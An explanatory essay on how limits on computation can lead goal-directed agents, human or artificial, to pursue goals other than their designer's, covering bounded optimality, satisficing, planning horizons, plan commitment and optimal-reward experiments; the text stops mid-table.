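# How limits on reasoning can give goal-directed agents misaligned goals

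## What do instrumental rationality and bounded rationality ask of an agent?

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a chess program. It is instrumentally rational when it takes the means that best serve its ends, given its beliefs. Bounded rationality is decision-making by an agent with limited time, computation, memory or information. Every known agent is bounded in this way. Often these limits only make the agent slightly less accurate, but sometimes they seem to change its goals. For example, a woman saves money each month for the deposit on a flat. Ten years after buying it, she still saves the same amount each month, with no plan for the money, and she turns down a holiday she would have enjoyed because it would reduce her balance.

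Living in the flat was a terminal goal for her, something she pursued for its own sake. Saving was an instrumental goal, or subgoal, which she pursued as a means to it. She now has the flat but is still saving. This need not be a mistake. If she is saving in case she falls ill or loses her job, saving is still a means, but to a different end. Her saving is puzzling only if nothing else she cares about would explain it.

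A state is a situation the agent can be in, an action is something it can do there, and a policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. Two numbers, reward and value, help to distinguish means from ends. A state's reward is how good that state is in itself, while its value is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward.

Take a saver with three states: Broke, Saved and Home. A year in Broke has a reward of −1, because she rents a room she dislikes. A year in Saved also has a reward of −1, since she is in the same room with a fuller bank account. Home has a reward of 10, and the example stops there. From Broke she can save, which takes her to Saved, or spend, which leaves her where she is. From Saved she can buy or hold on. Under the policy "save, then buy" the figures come out like this:

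| State | Reward | Action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke | −1 | save | −1 + 9 = 8 |
| Saved | −1 | buy | −1 + 10 = 9 |
| Home | 10 | none | 10 |

Saved has the same reward as Broke but nearly the same value as Home. Its value comes from buying the flat later. If she stays in Saved for twenty years without buying, her rewards add up to −20. A saver who mistook the value of 9 for a reward and counted it every year would wrongly prefer to keep waiting. She would count 27 for three years in Saved, but only 19 for one year in Saved followed by buying the flat.

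### Choosing the best act

In *Instrumental Rationality*, Way says that someone who decides to give up smoking would be rational to stop buying cigarettes and see less of other smokers, and irrational to take no means to quitting. Way adds that the principle behind this is hard to state properly, because it seems false that one ought to take the means to an end when they would be wicked or crazy. Instrumental rationality in the narrow sense leaves that problem aside and concerns how well an agent serves the ends it has, whatever anyone else thinks of them.

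Most means work only with some probability, and decision theory deals with such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* notes that some people see decision theory as containing a theory of instrumental rationality, or as being one. The Brains Blog's *Rational Powers in Action II* treats it as the model case of a contemporary theory and contrasts it with an older conception, in which the basic relation holds between two things a person is doing over time, such as making batter for the sake of making a cake. Decision theory concentrates on the moment of choice, when the rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

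The formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out with its axioms, is short. If an act leads to outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and $u(x_i)$ is the utility of an outcome to the agent, then

$$EU = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i).$$

A gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 gains €5 on average. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the average gain falls to zero, so an agent who cares only about money and values every euro equally prefers the even chance. In the saver's case, the utility of a whole path through the states is the sum of the rewards along it, and the expected utility of a policy is the value of the state where she starts. If she starts in Broke and plans to save and then buy, that value is 8.

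Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 that this sum represents the preferences of any agent who meets three conditions. The agent can rank every pair of prospects, and its rankings never form a cycle. It treats no prospect as infinitely better than another. If it prefers one prospect to a second, mixing the same third prospect into both does not reverse the preference. The theorem describes the agent's choices and doesn't assume that the agent calculates anything.

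Someone has to do the calculation, though, for the agent to choose correctly in a new case. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage described a problem case in which a person has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from things she already knows, so to comply fully with the theory she would have to compute it, even if that costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether one could amend the theory to allow for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to think that the attempt would end in paradox, but could not prove it.

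### Simon's objection

Twelve years earlier, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon had attacked the same ideal on factual grounds. He wrote that the classical model requires an agent to know exactly which outcomes each option could bring, with no unanticipated consequences. The agent must also assign a pay-off to every outcome, rank all the pay-offs consistently, and have definite probabilities where chance is involved. Simon found a "complete lack of evidence" that people do, or could do, these computations in choices of any complexity. He granted that introspection cannot settle the matter, since the unconscious might make better decisions than the conscious mind.

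Simon acknowledges that the paper rests on little data, and he speaks of "casual empiricism". His one calculation on the point comes from chess, where eight moves by each player in the middle game allow roughly $10^{24}$ legal lines of play. Using a simpler procedure that looks for a good move instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two positions. The sample is tiny and the estimate is rough, but more careful counting would not close a gap that large.

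Simon concluded that limits on computation are among the constraints of the problem an agent faces. How fast an animal can think restricts what it can do, just as its top running speed does. Part of what we call the environment may therefore lie inside the organism itself. He introduced the term "bounded rationality" for this programme in 1957.

He also came close to the distinction between reward and value. He suggested that an agent facing a series of choices can keep the problem manageable by splitting the pay-off of each into two parts: an immediate part, which he compared to consumption, and the "position" in which the choice leaves the agent for later, which he compared to saving. The agent has to estimate what a position is worth, because computing it precisely would require planning further ahead than it can. The saver's 9 was easy to calculate in a world of three states, but nobody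 can do that calculation in real life, so people rely on something rougher, such as a settled feeling that money in the bank is good.

### Four standards of rationality

Simon described how limited agents get by with approximations, and he allowed that these may not be the best available even at the agents' own level of computing power. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) compares four accounts of what would be best.

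*Perfect rationality* is the classical ideal, in which an agent at every instant does whatever maximises its expected utility, given what it has perceived so far. The agent need not be omniscient, but choosing takes computation, which takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments.

An agent with *calculative rationality* eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began to deliberate, however long that takes. Such a chess program finds the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long.

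An agent with *metalevel rationality* also optimises its own thinking. For each decision, it finds the best combination of deliberation and resulting act. The statistician I. J. Good called this "type II" rationality and defined it as maximising expected utility while taking into account the time and effort that deliberation takes. Savage's bettor could then decide that the prize isn't worth the labour, and guess. But deciding what to think about also takes thinking, and Russell and Subramanian point out that it is often harder than the original problem. An agent that did it perfectly would still have to think impossibly fast.

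*Bounded optimality* is their own proposal. They stop asking for the best act, or the best deliberation, and ask for the best program. Let $M$ be a machine and $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of all programs it can run. Let $\mathbf{E}$ be a set of environments, each with a probability $p(E)$, and let $U$ be a utility function over histories, that is, over everything that happens from start to finish. Running program $l$ on $M$ in environment $E$ produces one history, and $V(l, M, E)$ is the utility of that history. The score of the program is the average over environments, and the bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest score:

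$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} \; \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, V(l, M, E).$$

Perfect rationality is defined in the same way, except that one maximises over all possible mappings from percepts to actions, including those that no program on $M$ could carry out in time. A personal computer can run a program that searches a chess game to the end, but under tournament rules that program loses on the clock. But a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them has the best expected result against a given set of opponents, and the standard makes sense even if nobody knows which one it is.

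In a toy example of theirs, changing only the deadline changes which program is best, even though the quality of each answer stays the same. An agent has three decision rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. If the answer is due after 6 seconds, the best program runs the five-second rule, because the seven-second rule would finish too late. If the deadline falls at random within the first ten seconds, the seven-second rule alone scores 0.21 on average, while running the two-second rule and then the five-second rule scores 0.25, which no other program beats.

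Russell and Subramanian proved their results for agents about this simple and expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to reach with richer ones. They offered a weaker standard for richer agents, under which a program qualifies if running it on a machine faster by some constant factor would bring its worst-case performance up to that of any rival. *(Ir)rationality in AI*, a survey by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), reports that Russell's later lists replace metalevel rationality with Simon's bounded rationality. It describes bounded optimality as arguably the best of the four frameworks, though often difficult to attain.

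### Where the two ideals part

An act is instrumentally rational if it is the best means to the agent's ends, given the agent's beliefs. Bounded optimality applies to the agent's whole program, so an act passes if it comes from the program with the best overall score, even when the act taken alone is a poor one. Moral philosophers are familiar with a similar shift, from judging each act by its consequences to judging general rules by theirs. Russell and Subramanian mention the parallel, but add that the shift in moral philosophy was prompted by conflicts between individual and society and had nothing to do with the difficulty of computing.

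The two tests can give different results for goals as well as acts. In the formula, $U$ appears only in the score. Russell and Subramanian describe it as external to the agent. They say that it defines the problem the designer has to solve, and that a program need not represent it explicitly. So the candidates for $l_{\text{opt}}$ include programs that pursue $U$, programs that pursue something else, and programs with no recognisable goal. The optimal program is whichever behaves best by $U$. For example, a saver who can look only a year ahead might do better by valuing money for its own sake than by pursuing $U$.

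Russell and Subramanian do not take that last step. They treat an agent as a sequence of decision rules and are concerned first with what it does, whether or not it thinks. But the step follows from the definition, which does not rule out a program with the "wrong" goal. Such a program will be the best one whenever its goal leads to better behaviour in the time available. How often that happens can't be worked out from a definition.

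A goal that differs from $U$ is also not necessarily misaligned. If the best program for a machine includes a liking for money, then a machine running that program scores as high on $U$ as it can. But the score is an average over environments, so the best program can still do badly in a particular one. The woman with the flat may have a habit that helps most people for most of their lives but doesn't help her. The result also holds only for the machine and environments used in the formula, so the same program may not be the best one elsewhere.

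A goal is misaligned if pursuing it does badly by some standard, which has to be specified. The standard may be the agent's own terminal goals, as when the saver misses a holiday that she would have preferred to the money. It may be the designer's objective, the measure by which the agent's maker, or the process that shaped the agent, evaluates its behaviour. If a company builds a budgeting program to get its customers into flats, and the program steers them into keeping their balances high for ever, the program's goal is misaligned with the company's objective. The standard may also be the interests of other people, as when the saver will not repay her brother because her balance would fall.

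An agent can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. A competent burglar serves his own ends well but his neighbours' ends badly. A budgeting program that keeps balances high may be what a bank ordered and still be bad for the bank's customers. A machine may have no ends beyond those in its program, so it can pursue its terminal goal without error even if that goal is misaligned by the standard of the people who made it. $U$ can stand for any of these standards, and the best program for one need not be the best for another.

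In *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, a preprint on AI alignment, Morris (2025) states that the tension between instrumental and bounded rationality "compels" agents to take up goals that might or might not serve their own interests, or other people's. The claim is a single sentence, and Morris does not derive it.

The definitions do not show that limits compel an agent to adopt misaligned goals, since some limited agents will do best by pursuing exactly the ends they are supposed to have. Limits can even bring agents closer to one another's interests. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. When unlimited reasoners play a fixed number of rounds, constant defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither gains by departing alone. Russell and Subramanian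 cite Neyman's 1985 theorem that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are simple machines whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

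## How does an agent with limited computation choose its means?

A bounded-optimal program gets the best results its machine allows, but the definition does not describe how such a program works. The program can't examine every plan. Suppose the saver has 30 things she could do with her money each year and wants the best plan for the next ten years. There are $30^{10}$ sequences of choices, or about $5.9 \times 10^{14}$. A computer that checked a million of them every second would need almost nineteen years to finish, which is longer than the period she is planning for.

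Now suppose she decides that she will have the deposit for a flat at the end of year five. She searches for the best way to get the deposit by then, and then for the best plan for the next five years, starting with the deposit. Each search covers $30^5$ sequences, so together they cover about $4.9 \times 10^7$, which the same computer can check in 49 seconds. But she fixed the midpoint before she knew whether the best plan passed through it. The best plan may be to spend the first five years' money on training for a better-paid job and buy a larger flat in year nine, and neither search can find it.

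All the methods that limited agents use involve some trade of this kind. They differ in what they leave out.

### Settling for good enough

Satisficing means taking an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. In an example from Simon, a man selling his house decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price. This is his aspiration level, and he treats every offer above it as satisfactory, whether it is $16,000 or $25,000. Treating the two alike looks irrational, since anyone would prefer the larger sum. Simon's first answer was that the seller may never have both offers at once, because they arrive one at a time and he has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next.

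The seller only has to answer yes or no to each offer. If one offer in ten is good enough and the offers come in random order, he will look at about ten on average, whether there are a hundred buyers or a million. Satisficing saves even more effort when an agent's aims have no common measure. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and pleasantness can set a minimum for each without deciding how much salary a mild climate is worth. The drawback is that a satisficer learns nothing about the options after the first acceptable one.

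In an earlier draft of the same paper, Simon suggested that the aspiration level rises when a person easily finds satisfactory options and falls when they are hard to find. A person who finds nothing can also widen the range of options under consideration, and Simon thought that more persistent organisms would rely more on this. He called the principle about rising and falling levels "vague", but in simple cases one can calculate where the level should be. Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and waiting for each new one costs the seller $200. If he holds an offer of $r$ dollars, one more offer improves on it by $(20{,}000 - r)^2 / 20{,}000$ on average. He should accept once that gain no longer exceeds the cost of waiting, so the best level solves

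$$\frac{(20{,}000 - r)^2}{20{,}000} = 200,$$

which gives $r = 18{,}000$. If waiting costs $800 instead, the best level drops to $16,000, in line with Simon's suggestion.

The calculation requires the seller to know how offers vary, and he often doesn't. Russell and Subramanian accept that optimal aspiration levels exist for certain problems, but they object that work on satisficing adjusted the level and left the rest of the agent's design fixed.

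### Looking a few steps ahead

An agent can also search every sequence of actions up to some planning depth $d$ and estimate what lies beyond. Let $R(s)$ be the reward of state $s$, let $P(s' \mid s, a)$ be the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and let $h(s)$ be a rough estimate of the value of $s$. Then

$$V_0(s) = h(s), \qquad V_d(s) = R(s) + \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{d-1}(s').$$

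To find the value at depth 3, the agent needs the values of the next states at depth 2. To find those, it needs values at depth 1, and so on until it reaches the estimates.

In the earlier saver example, the rewards are −1 in Broke and Saved and 10 in Home. Suppose the saver's estimate of a state is just that state's own reward. At depth 1, saving and spending both score −1 − 1 = −2, so she has no reason to prefer saving. At depth 2, she sees that saving and then buying scores 8, while spending first scores −3.

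She could also stay at depth 1 and improve her estimate. If she feels that being in Saved is worth 9, then saving scores −1 + 9 = 8, and she makes the right choice without thinking about the flat. A good estimate can replace deeper search, which takes much more computation. With 30 options a step, a search to depth 4 covers 810,000 sequences and a search to depth 5 covers 24.3 million, so a computer thirty times faster can search only one step deeper in the same time.

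The agent depends entirely on $h$ for anything past the last step it searches. If a bad outcome falls just beyond that step and $h$ doesn't reflect it, the agent cannot take it into account. Game programmers call this the horizon effect. Programs for games with several players sometimes reduce computation further by assuming that all the rivals are allied, which may also be false.

Simon doubted that human chess players need a finely graded estimate of every position. He proposed that a player looks for clearly won positions, picks a move that seems to lead to one, and then checks the opponent's replies. If a reply spoils the plan, the player tries another move. The method works only if the player can recognise a good share of the winning positions. An opponent can also exploit it by looking for lines that the player has misjudged. Simon noted that a player may consider only one part of the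 board, which lets the opponent attack in another.

Programs don't have to fix their search depth in advance. Russell and Subramanian mention game programs that search to depth 1, then depth 2, and keep going deeper, so that they always have an answer when time runs out.

### Stored values and habits

An agent that has worked out a value once can keep it and avoid working it out again. In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, a common form of storage is a table of Q-values. The number $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well afterwards. The saver needs four of them:

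| State | Action | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Broke | save | 8 |
| Broke | spend | 7 |
| Saved | buy | 9 |
| Saved | hold on | 8 |

To choose, she compares two numbers and picks the larger. A habit is cheaper still, since it stores only the act: when broke, save.

The values in the table can become wrong when the world changes. Suppose the flats in her town turn out to be damp, so that the reward of Home falls from 10 to 2. The correct value of Saved falls at once from 9 to 1, and that of Broke from 8 to 0. Someone who plans afresh with the new information will work out the new values, while someone who consults the table will still find a 9 for Saved. A simple learning method such as Q-learning corrects an entry only after the agent has taken the action and seen what follows, and the correction then spreads to earlier steps one at a time. A pure habit has no stored value to correct, so the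 agent needs some other way to find out that the action is no longer worthwhile.

An agent's memory is also finite. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a bounded agent by a finite set of internal states, a starting state, a rule that updates the internal state after each action and observation, and a policy that chooses actions based only on the internal state. This definition covers game-playing systems such as MuZero. Such an agent must therefore sometimes treat different pasts as the same. If it receives one of two signals each year, there are 1,024 possible histories after ten years. An agent with 1,000 internal states can't tell them all apart, and it will choose in the same way after any two histories that lead to the same state. For example, a saver who remembered only her balance could not tell whether she was still saving for a flat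 or already lived in one.

### Splitting the problem into subgoals

The fixed midpoint in the ten-year plan was a subgoal. Subgoals work well when the agent can pursue each one without disturbing the others. The standard example of subgoals that interfere with each other is the Sussman anomaly, named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. Block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The agent must build a tower with A on B and B on C, moving one block at a time and only when nothing is on top of it.

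Three moves are enough if the planner puts C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. A planner that treats "A on B" and "B on C" as separate subgoals, and finishes one before considering the other, needs more. If it starts with "A on B", it removes C and puts A on B, but then has to take A off to put B on C and put A back afterward, which makes five moves. If it starts with "B on C", it puts B on C while C is still on A, then has to remove both to free A, and needs seven moves in total. In both orders, it has to undo the first subgoal to achieve the second.

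Here the planner only wastes a few moves, because it can reverse them. If a saver sells her car to raise the deposit and then finds that she needed the car to keep her job, she may not be able to reverse the sale as easily.

But a problem can be split without losing anything. In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) give the example of a consumer who decides how much to spend in each of two periods. Her spending in the first period affects the second only through her savings, which they call a "bridge" between the two. So she can first work out how well she would do in the second period with each possible amount of savings, then use those results to choose how much to spend in the first.

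Suppose she has €100 for the two periods, with no interest and no other income, and her utility in each period is the square root of what she spends. If she compares all the amounts she could carry over, she will choose €50, which gives a total utility of about 14.1. If she had instead fixed a subgoal of saving €80 beforehand, her total utility would be at most about 13.4.

The same approach works for the ten-year plan if the saver's balance after five years can take only 1,000 different values and nothing else about her past matters. She searches the first five years once and the last five years once for each balance. This takes about $2.4 \times 10^{10}$ sequences, which is 500 times as many as with a fixed midpoint but about 24,000 times fewer than the full search, and she is sure to find the best plan. If something else about her past does matter, a record of balances alone will mislead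 her. For example, spending freely now may raise the standard of living she needs later to feel equally well off.

### Sticking to a plan

So far the agent has finished planning before it acts. But the world may change while the agent thinks, and the longer it thinks, the more likely its assumptions are to be out of date. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) proposes that an agent should treat the plans it has adopted as commitments that restrict what it thinks about next. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting works out how to get there on time, ignores options that would make her miss it, and plans the rest of the day on the assumption that she will be there.

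Her plans can be partial. She may decide to buy a book at the bookshop without deciding which way to walk or which credit card to use. She must settle these details before she can carry out the plan, so the plan gives her a specific problem to work on instead of the general question of what to do with her day.

In the design that Bratman and colleagues describe, each new option goes through a filter that removes options incompatible with existing plans. To be worth having, the filter must take much less computation than deliberation, so it may have to be crude. A crude filter lets some incompatible options through and blocks some compatible ones. Since nobody can foresee everything, a second mechanism, the override, reopens a plan when an incompatible option meets certain conditions. The agent is being *cautious* when such an option triggers the override and *bold* when it doesn't.

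They illustrate this with an imaginary repair robot called Rosie, which sets out to mend a computer terminal with a faulty display. Rosie assumes the picture tube has burnt out and brings a new one.

| What the robot finds | Does it reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is off, and turning it up is far cheaper than a new tube | Yes | It changes its plan, and caution pays |
| Repairing the old tube would be slightly better than replacing it | Yes | It changes its plan, but the thinking cost more than it gained |
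| The old tube would work after a repair but is likely to fail again soon | Yes | It keeps its plan, so the thinking gained nothing |
| A spare tube on the spot is worse than the one it brought | No | Boldness pays |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing them would be easy | No | Boldness does not pay |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would crowd out important work | No | Boldness pays |

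In the last case the robot installs the worse tube, although it would have chosen the better one if it had compared them. Bratman and colleagues argue that this isn't a flaw in the robot's design, because the better tube wouldn't have been worth the time spent comparing. An observer who judged only the choice of tube would call it a mistake.

They also argue that no design can avoid the bad cases altogether. To reconsider only when it is worthwhile, the robot would need to know the answer beforehand, and then it could switch without deliberating. A less sensitive override saves the robot some useless thinking but makes it miss more opportunities, and a more sensitive one does the opposite. The sensible setting depends on the typical case. If tubes are expensive, the robot should usually reconsider before replacing one, even though this will sometimes waste time.

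People seem to commit themselves in a similar way. Cheng et al. (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, had participants steer towards either of two equally desirable destinations in simple navigation games. When an unexpected drift made the original destination the worse choice, people kept heading for it, which an agent driven purely by desire would not do. They also avoided paths that would have left both destinations open. The stakes were low, so the effort of rethinking may well have outweighed what the players lost by persisting.

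### How often should an agent reconsider?

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world for testing agents, in which an agent moves tiles across a grid to fill holes while objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter chooses. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) uses a simplified version to compare bold agents, which complete their current plan before thinking again, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. In these experiments, an agent's performance depended on how often it reconsidered, how fast the world changed, how much the agent knew, and how reliably its actions worked.

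Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the comparison on a larger scale in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to maintain its fuel supply and could earn extra points by matching the shapes of tiles and holes. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change and ran each combination 51 times, for a total of 7,854 runs of 80,000 time steps each. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before completing its plan, while the least committed stopped to weigh every change it noticed.

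The most committed agent scored significantly higher than the least committed one at nine of the eleven rates of change, though Pollack describes the difference as "not enormous". At the slowest and fastest rates there was no significant difference. The advantage of commitment grew as the world sped up, peaked, and then shrank. According to Pollack, an agent in a slow world has few new options to consider and plenty of time to consider them. In a faster world, deliberation uses up time the agent needs for acting, so commitment helps more. When the world changes faster still, the agent fails at most of its tasks anyway, and it loses more by ignoring each opportunity.

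Stronger commitment also improved the results only within a certain range. Above or below that range, changing the level of commitment made no further difference.

In this experiment, the value of commitment depended on how fast the world changed, but constant reconsideration didn't come out clearly ahead at any speed. One shouldn't read too much into that, because plans in the Tileworld are short, and an agent that holds on to one for too long loses some points and moves on to the next hole. Somebody with a ten-year plan has much more to lose by not reconsidering it. We also can't tell from a score when an agent *ought* to undo a commitment. Philosophers are still working on that problem, including Cariani in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*.

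### Paying to depart from a default

The methods above differ in their machinery, but one can also model limited thinking in general, as a cost of departing from what the agent would do without thinking. Let $p_0(a)$ be the probability that the agent takes action $a$ by default, and let $U(a)$ be the utility of that action. The agent chooses new probabilities $p(a)$ to maximise

$$\sum_a p(a)\,U(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}.$$

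The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the default, in units of information. The number $\beta$ reflects how cheap thinking is: the larger it is, the less the agent pays for each unit. Setting the derivative to zero, with the condition that the probabilities add up to one, gives

$$p(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\, e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b p_0(b)\, e^{\beta U(b)}}.$$

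The agent multiplies each action's default weight by a factor that grows with the action's utility. In Broke, saving is worth 8 to the saver and spending for a year first is worth 7. Suppose she saves only 10% of the time by default. With $\beta = 0$ she doesn't think, so she still saves 10% of the time. This rises to 23% with $\beta = 1$, 69% with $\beta = 3$ and 94% with $\beta = 5$.

An agent can choose actions with these probabilities without calculating them. It draws an action at random from the default distribution, accepts it with probability $e^{\beta(U(a) - T)}$, where $T$ is the highest utility available, and draws again if it rejects the action. With $\beta = 3$, the saver always accepts saving when it occurs to her and accepts spending about one time in twenty. On average she considers about seven ideas before accepting one, whereas an unthinking saver takes the first. This is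 satisficing with a softer threshold, and $T$ serves as the aspiration level.

The default therefore has a lasting influence. An action with a default probability of zero keeps a probability of zero however good it is, because it never comes to mind. If an action has a default probability of one in a million, its utility must exceed that of the usual choice by about $13.8/\beta$ before the agent is as likely to take it as the usual choice. That difference can be very large for an agent with little capacity for thought. These results depend on how the model measures the effort of thinking, which may not be accurate for a given person or machine.

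### Choosing the shortcut

An agent that can use several of these methods still has to pick one. Resource-rational analysis, which the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, treats this as a rational choice too. Benthall and Lujan describe it as a development of rational analysis, an older approach that explains a mental operation by the goals it serves, even when the resulting behaviour looks suboptimal at first. The newer version counts the cost of thinking as part of the agent's utility. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of methods the agent can run, $U(m)$ is the utility of what method $m$ leads it to do, and $C(m)$ is the cost of running it, the best method is

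$$m^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{m \in \mathcal{H}} \; \big( \mathbb{E}[U(m)] - C(m) \big).$$

Suppose that following her habit gives the saver an outcome worth 6 on average and takes no effort. Looking two years ahead gives 8, minus 1 for the effort of thinking, and a full ten-year plan gives 9, minus 5. The three methods are then worth 6, 7 and 4, so she should look two years ahead. If the outcomes mattered only a tenth as much and thinking took the same effort, she should follow her habit. On this view, it makes sense for the same person to plan the purchase of a flat carefully and buy the same bread every week without thinking. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi judge bounded optimality to be the closest of Russell's standards to weighing utility against the computation used.

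Researchers can use the approach to predict which shortcuts people will use and when they will change them. But they have to decide which methods are available and how much time and effort each one takes. If they choose those amounts after seeing the behaviour, they can make almost anything look rational. The explanation is convincing only if they have measured the time and effort independently, for example by timing people's decisions.

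The objection in principle to metalevel rationality applies here too, because finding $m^*$ also takes computation. The saver would have to estimate how well each method would serve her, and then decide how much effort to put into that estimate. Russell and Subramanian think this problem has no solution for a single decision in isolation, but becomes manageable for a program that will make many decisions. If finding a good method takes 1,000 units of effort and the method saves 2 units per decision, the savings equal the effort of the search after 500 decisions.

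The agent need not do that search itself, since evolution, training or a designer may already have done it. Russell and Subramanian mention a technique for working out part of the problem in advance, so that the agent can quickly estimate whether more thinking is worth the time. They add that there is no reason to suppose such approximations are optimal. Simon's satisficer avoids the regress more simply, because it stops at the first acceptable option and never estimates what it would take to get more information.

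In each case the agent relies on a rule that it does not check while it is running. The rule suits the conditions under which evolution, training or the designer selected it. If those conditions change, the agent may keep using it for a long time, because the rule saves effort by letting the agent skip the thinking that would reveal the problem.

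## Why can a limited agent do better with a goal other than its designer's?

Evolution, training or a designer can select an agent's goals as well as its shortcuts. In reinforcement learning, designers usually give the agent their own objective as its reward, so the same objective both measures how well the agent behaves and guides its choices. Under bounded optimality, the objective that guides the agent can differ from the one that measures its behavior, because the best program for a machine may pursue something other than $U$. Only experiments can show whether this ever happens, and *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes a way to run them.

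### Choosing a reward by its results

The *optimal reward problem* is to find the reward that makes a particular agent do best by somebody else's measure. Let $A(r)$ be the agent when it pursues reward $r$, let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of candidate rewards, and let $P$ give the probabilities of the environments it may face. Running the agent in environment $E$ produces a history $h$, which the designer scores as $F(h)$. The optimal reward is

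$$r^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, E \rangle} \big[ F(h) \big].$$

The designer tests a candidate reward $r$ by letting the agent pursue it for its whole life and then measuring only $F$, not how much $r$ the agent collected. If the designer's own reward is among the candidates, the best candidate will score at least as high as that reward, but may not score higher. Sorg (2011) concedes in *The Optimal Reward Problem* that an agent that is bad at maximising one reward will generally be bad at maximising others, so it isn't obvious that a different reward would help.

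Singh, Lewis and Barto tested this with a simulated animal on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The animal scores a point for each step on which it is not hungry. Water earns no points, but a thirsty animal can't eat. The animal learns by Q-learning, and they tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Every reward that beat the best eating-only reward also penalised thirst. The best penalty was about 0.04 a step. Some rewards made the animal drink so often that it had too little time to eat.

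With enough time, an animal using Q-learning would learn that water leads to food. But Q-learning spreads corrections back only one step at a time, and this animal lives for 75,000 steps. It has less to learn if it dislikes thirst from the start.

The best reward can even reverse the designer's preferences. In one of Sorg's experiments, an agent can eat worms or use them as bait to catch fish, and the designer values a fish at 1 and a worm at 0.04. Fishing takes about 12,000 steps to learn, because the agent has to carry a worm around several barriers without eating it. An agent that lives for 20,000 steps could learn to fish, but it would die before it caught enough fish to make up for the time spent learning. The best reward that Sorg found for lives of this length is high for worms and negative for fish, which stops the agent from trying to fish.

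For lives of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward function gives a high reward for eating fish and penalises eating worms, so that the agent doesn't eat its bait on the way. Sorg also tested agents that kept the designer's ranking, with only the overall level of reward adjusted. They gained from fishing only when their lives reached about 40,000 steps. An agent that acts at random more often is more likely to eat the bait by accident, so it needs a longer life to gain from fishing.

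### Finding food beyond the planning horizon

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested several limits other than a short life, using a simulated bird on a three-by-three grid. Each row of the grid is a dead-end corridor, and a worm lies at the far end of one of them. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

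In the first experiment, the bird can see where the worm is. It plans by searching to a fixed depth and assumes that everything beyond the last step is worth nothing. From the worst starting positions, it has to look 8 steps ahead to find a plan in which it eats a worm. If it can't look that far, all its plans score zero and it picks an action at random.

Sorg and colleagues added a reward for novelty. If $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took action $a$ in state $s$, its reward is

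$$R(s,a) = \beta_E\, \phi_E(s) + \beta_c \left( 1 - \frac{1}{c} \right),$$

where $\phi_E(s)$ is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise. An action that it took in the same state one step ago earns nothing for novelty, while one it took ten steps ago earns 90% of the full amount. A bird with no worm in range now goes where it hasn't been lately, which is a better way to search than wandering.

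A computer search chose the weights $\beta_E$ and $\beta_c$ separately for each planning depth. At depth 0 the bird doesn't plan, so its reward makes no difference. At depth 8 or more, it already behaves as well as possible when it pursues worms alone. Rewarding novelty helped at the depths in between. At some of them, the bird rewarded for novelty did at least as well as a worm-only bird that looked two steps further ahead. With five actions to choose from, looking two steps further means searching 25 times as many action sequences.

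Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern with other limits, with a substitute goal helping most when an agent is neither helpless nor unlimited. An unlimited agent gains nothing from a substitute because it already gets the best possible score by pursuing the designer's objective. The search chose new weights at every depth, so the results don't show how a bird would do if it kept its old reward after learning to look further.

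In the second experiment, the bird can plan any number of steps ahead, but it can see a worm only when standing on it. It has no memory of where it has looked, and it plans with a model in which its current observation is the complete state of the world. Sorg and colleagues ran each version for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials.

| Agent | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
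|---|---|---|---|---|
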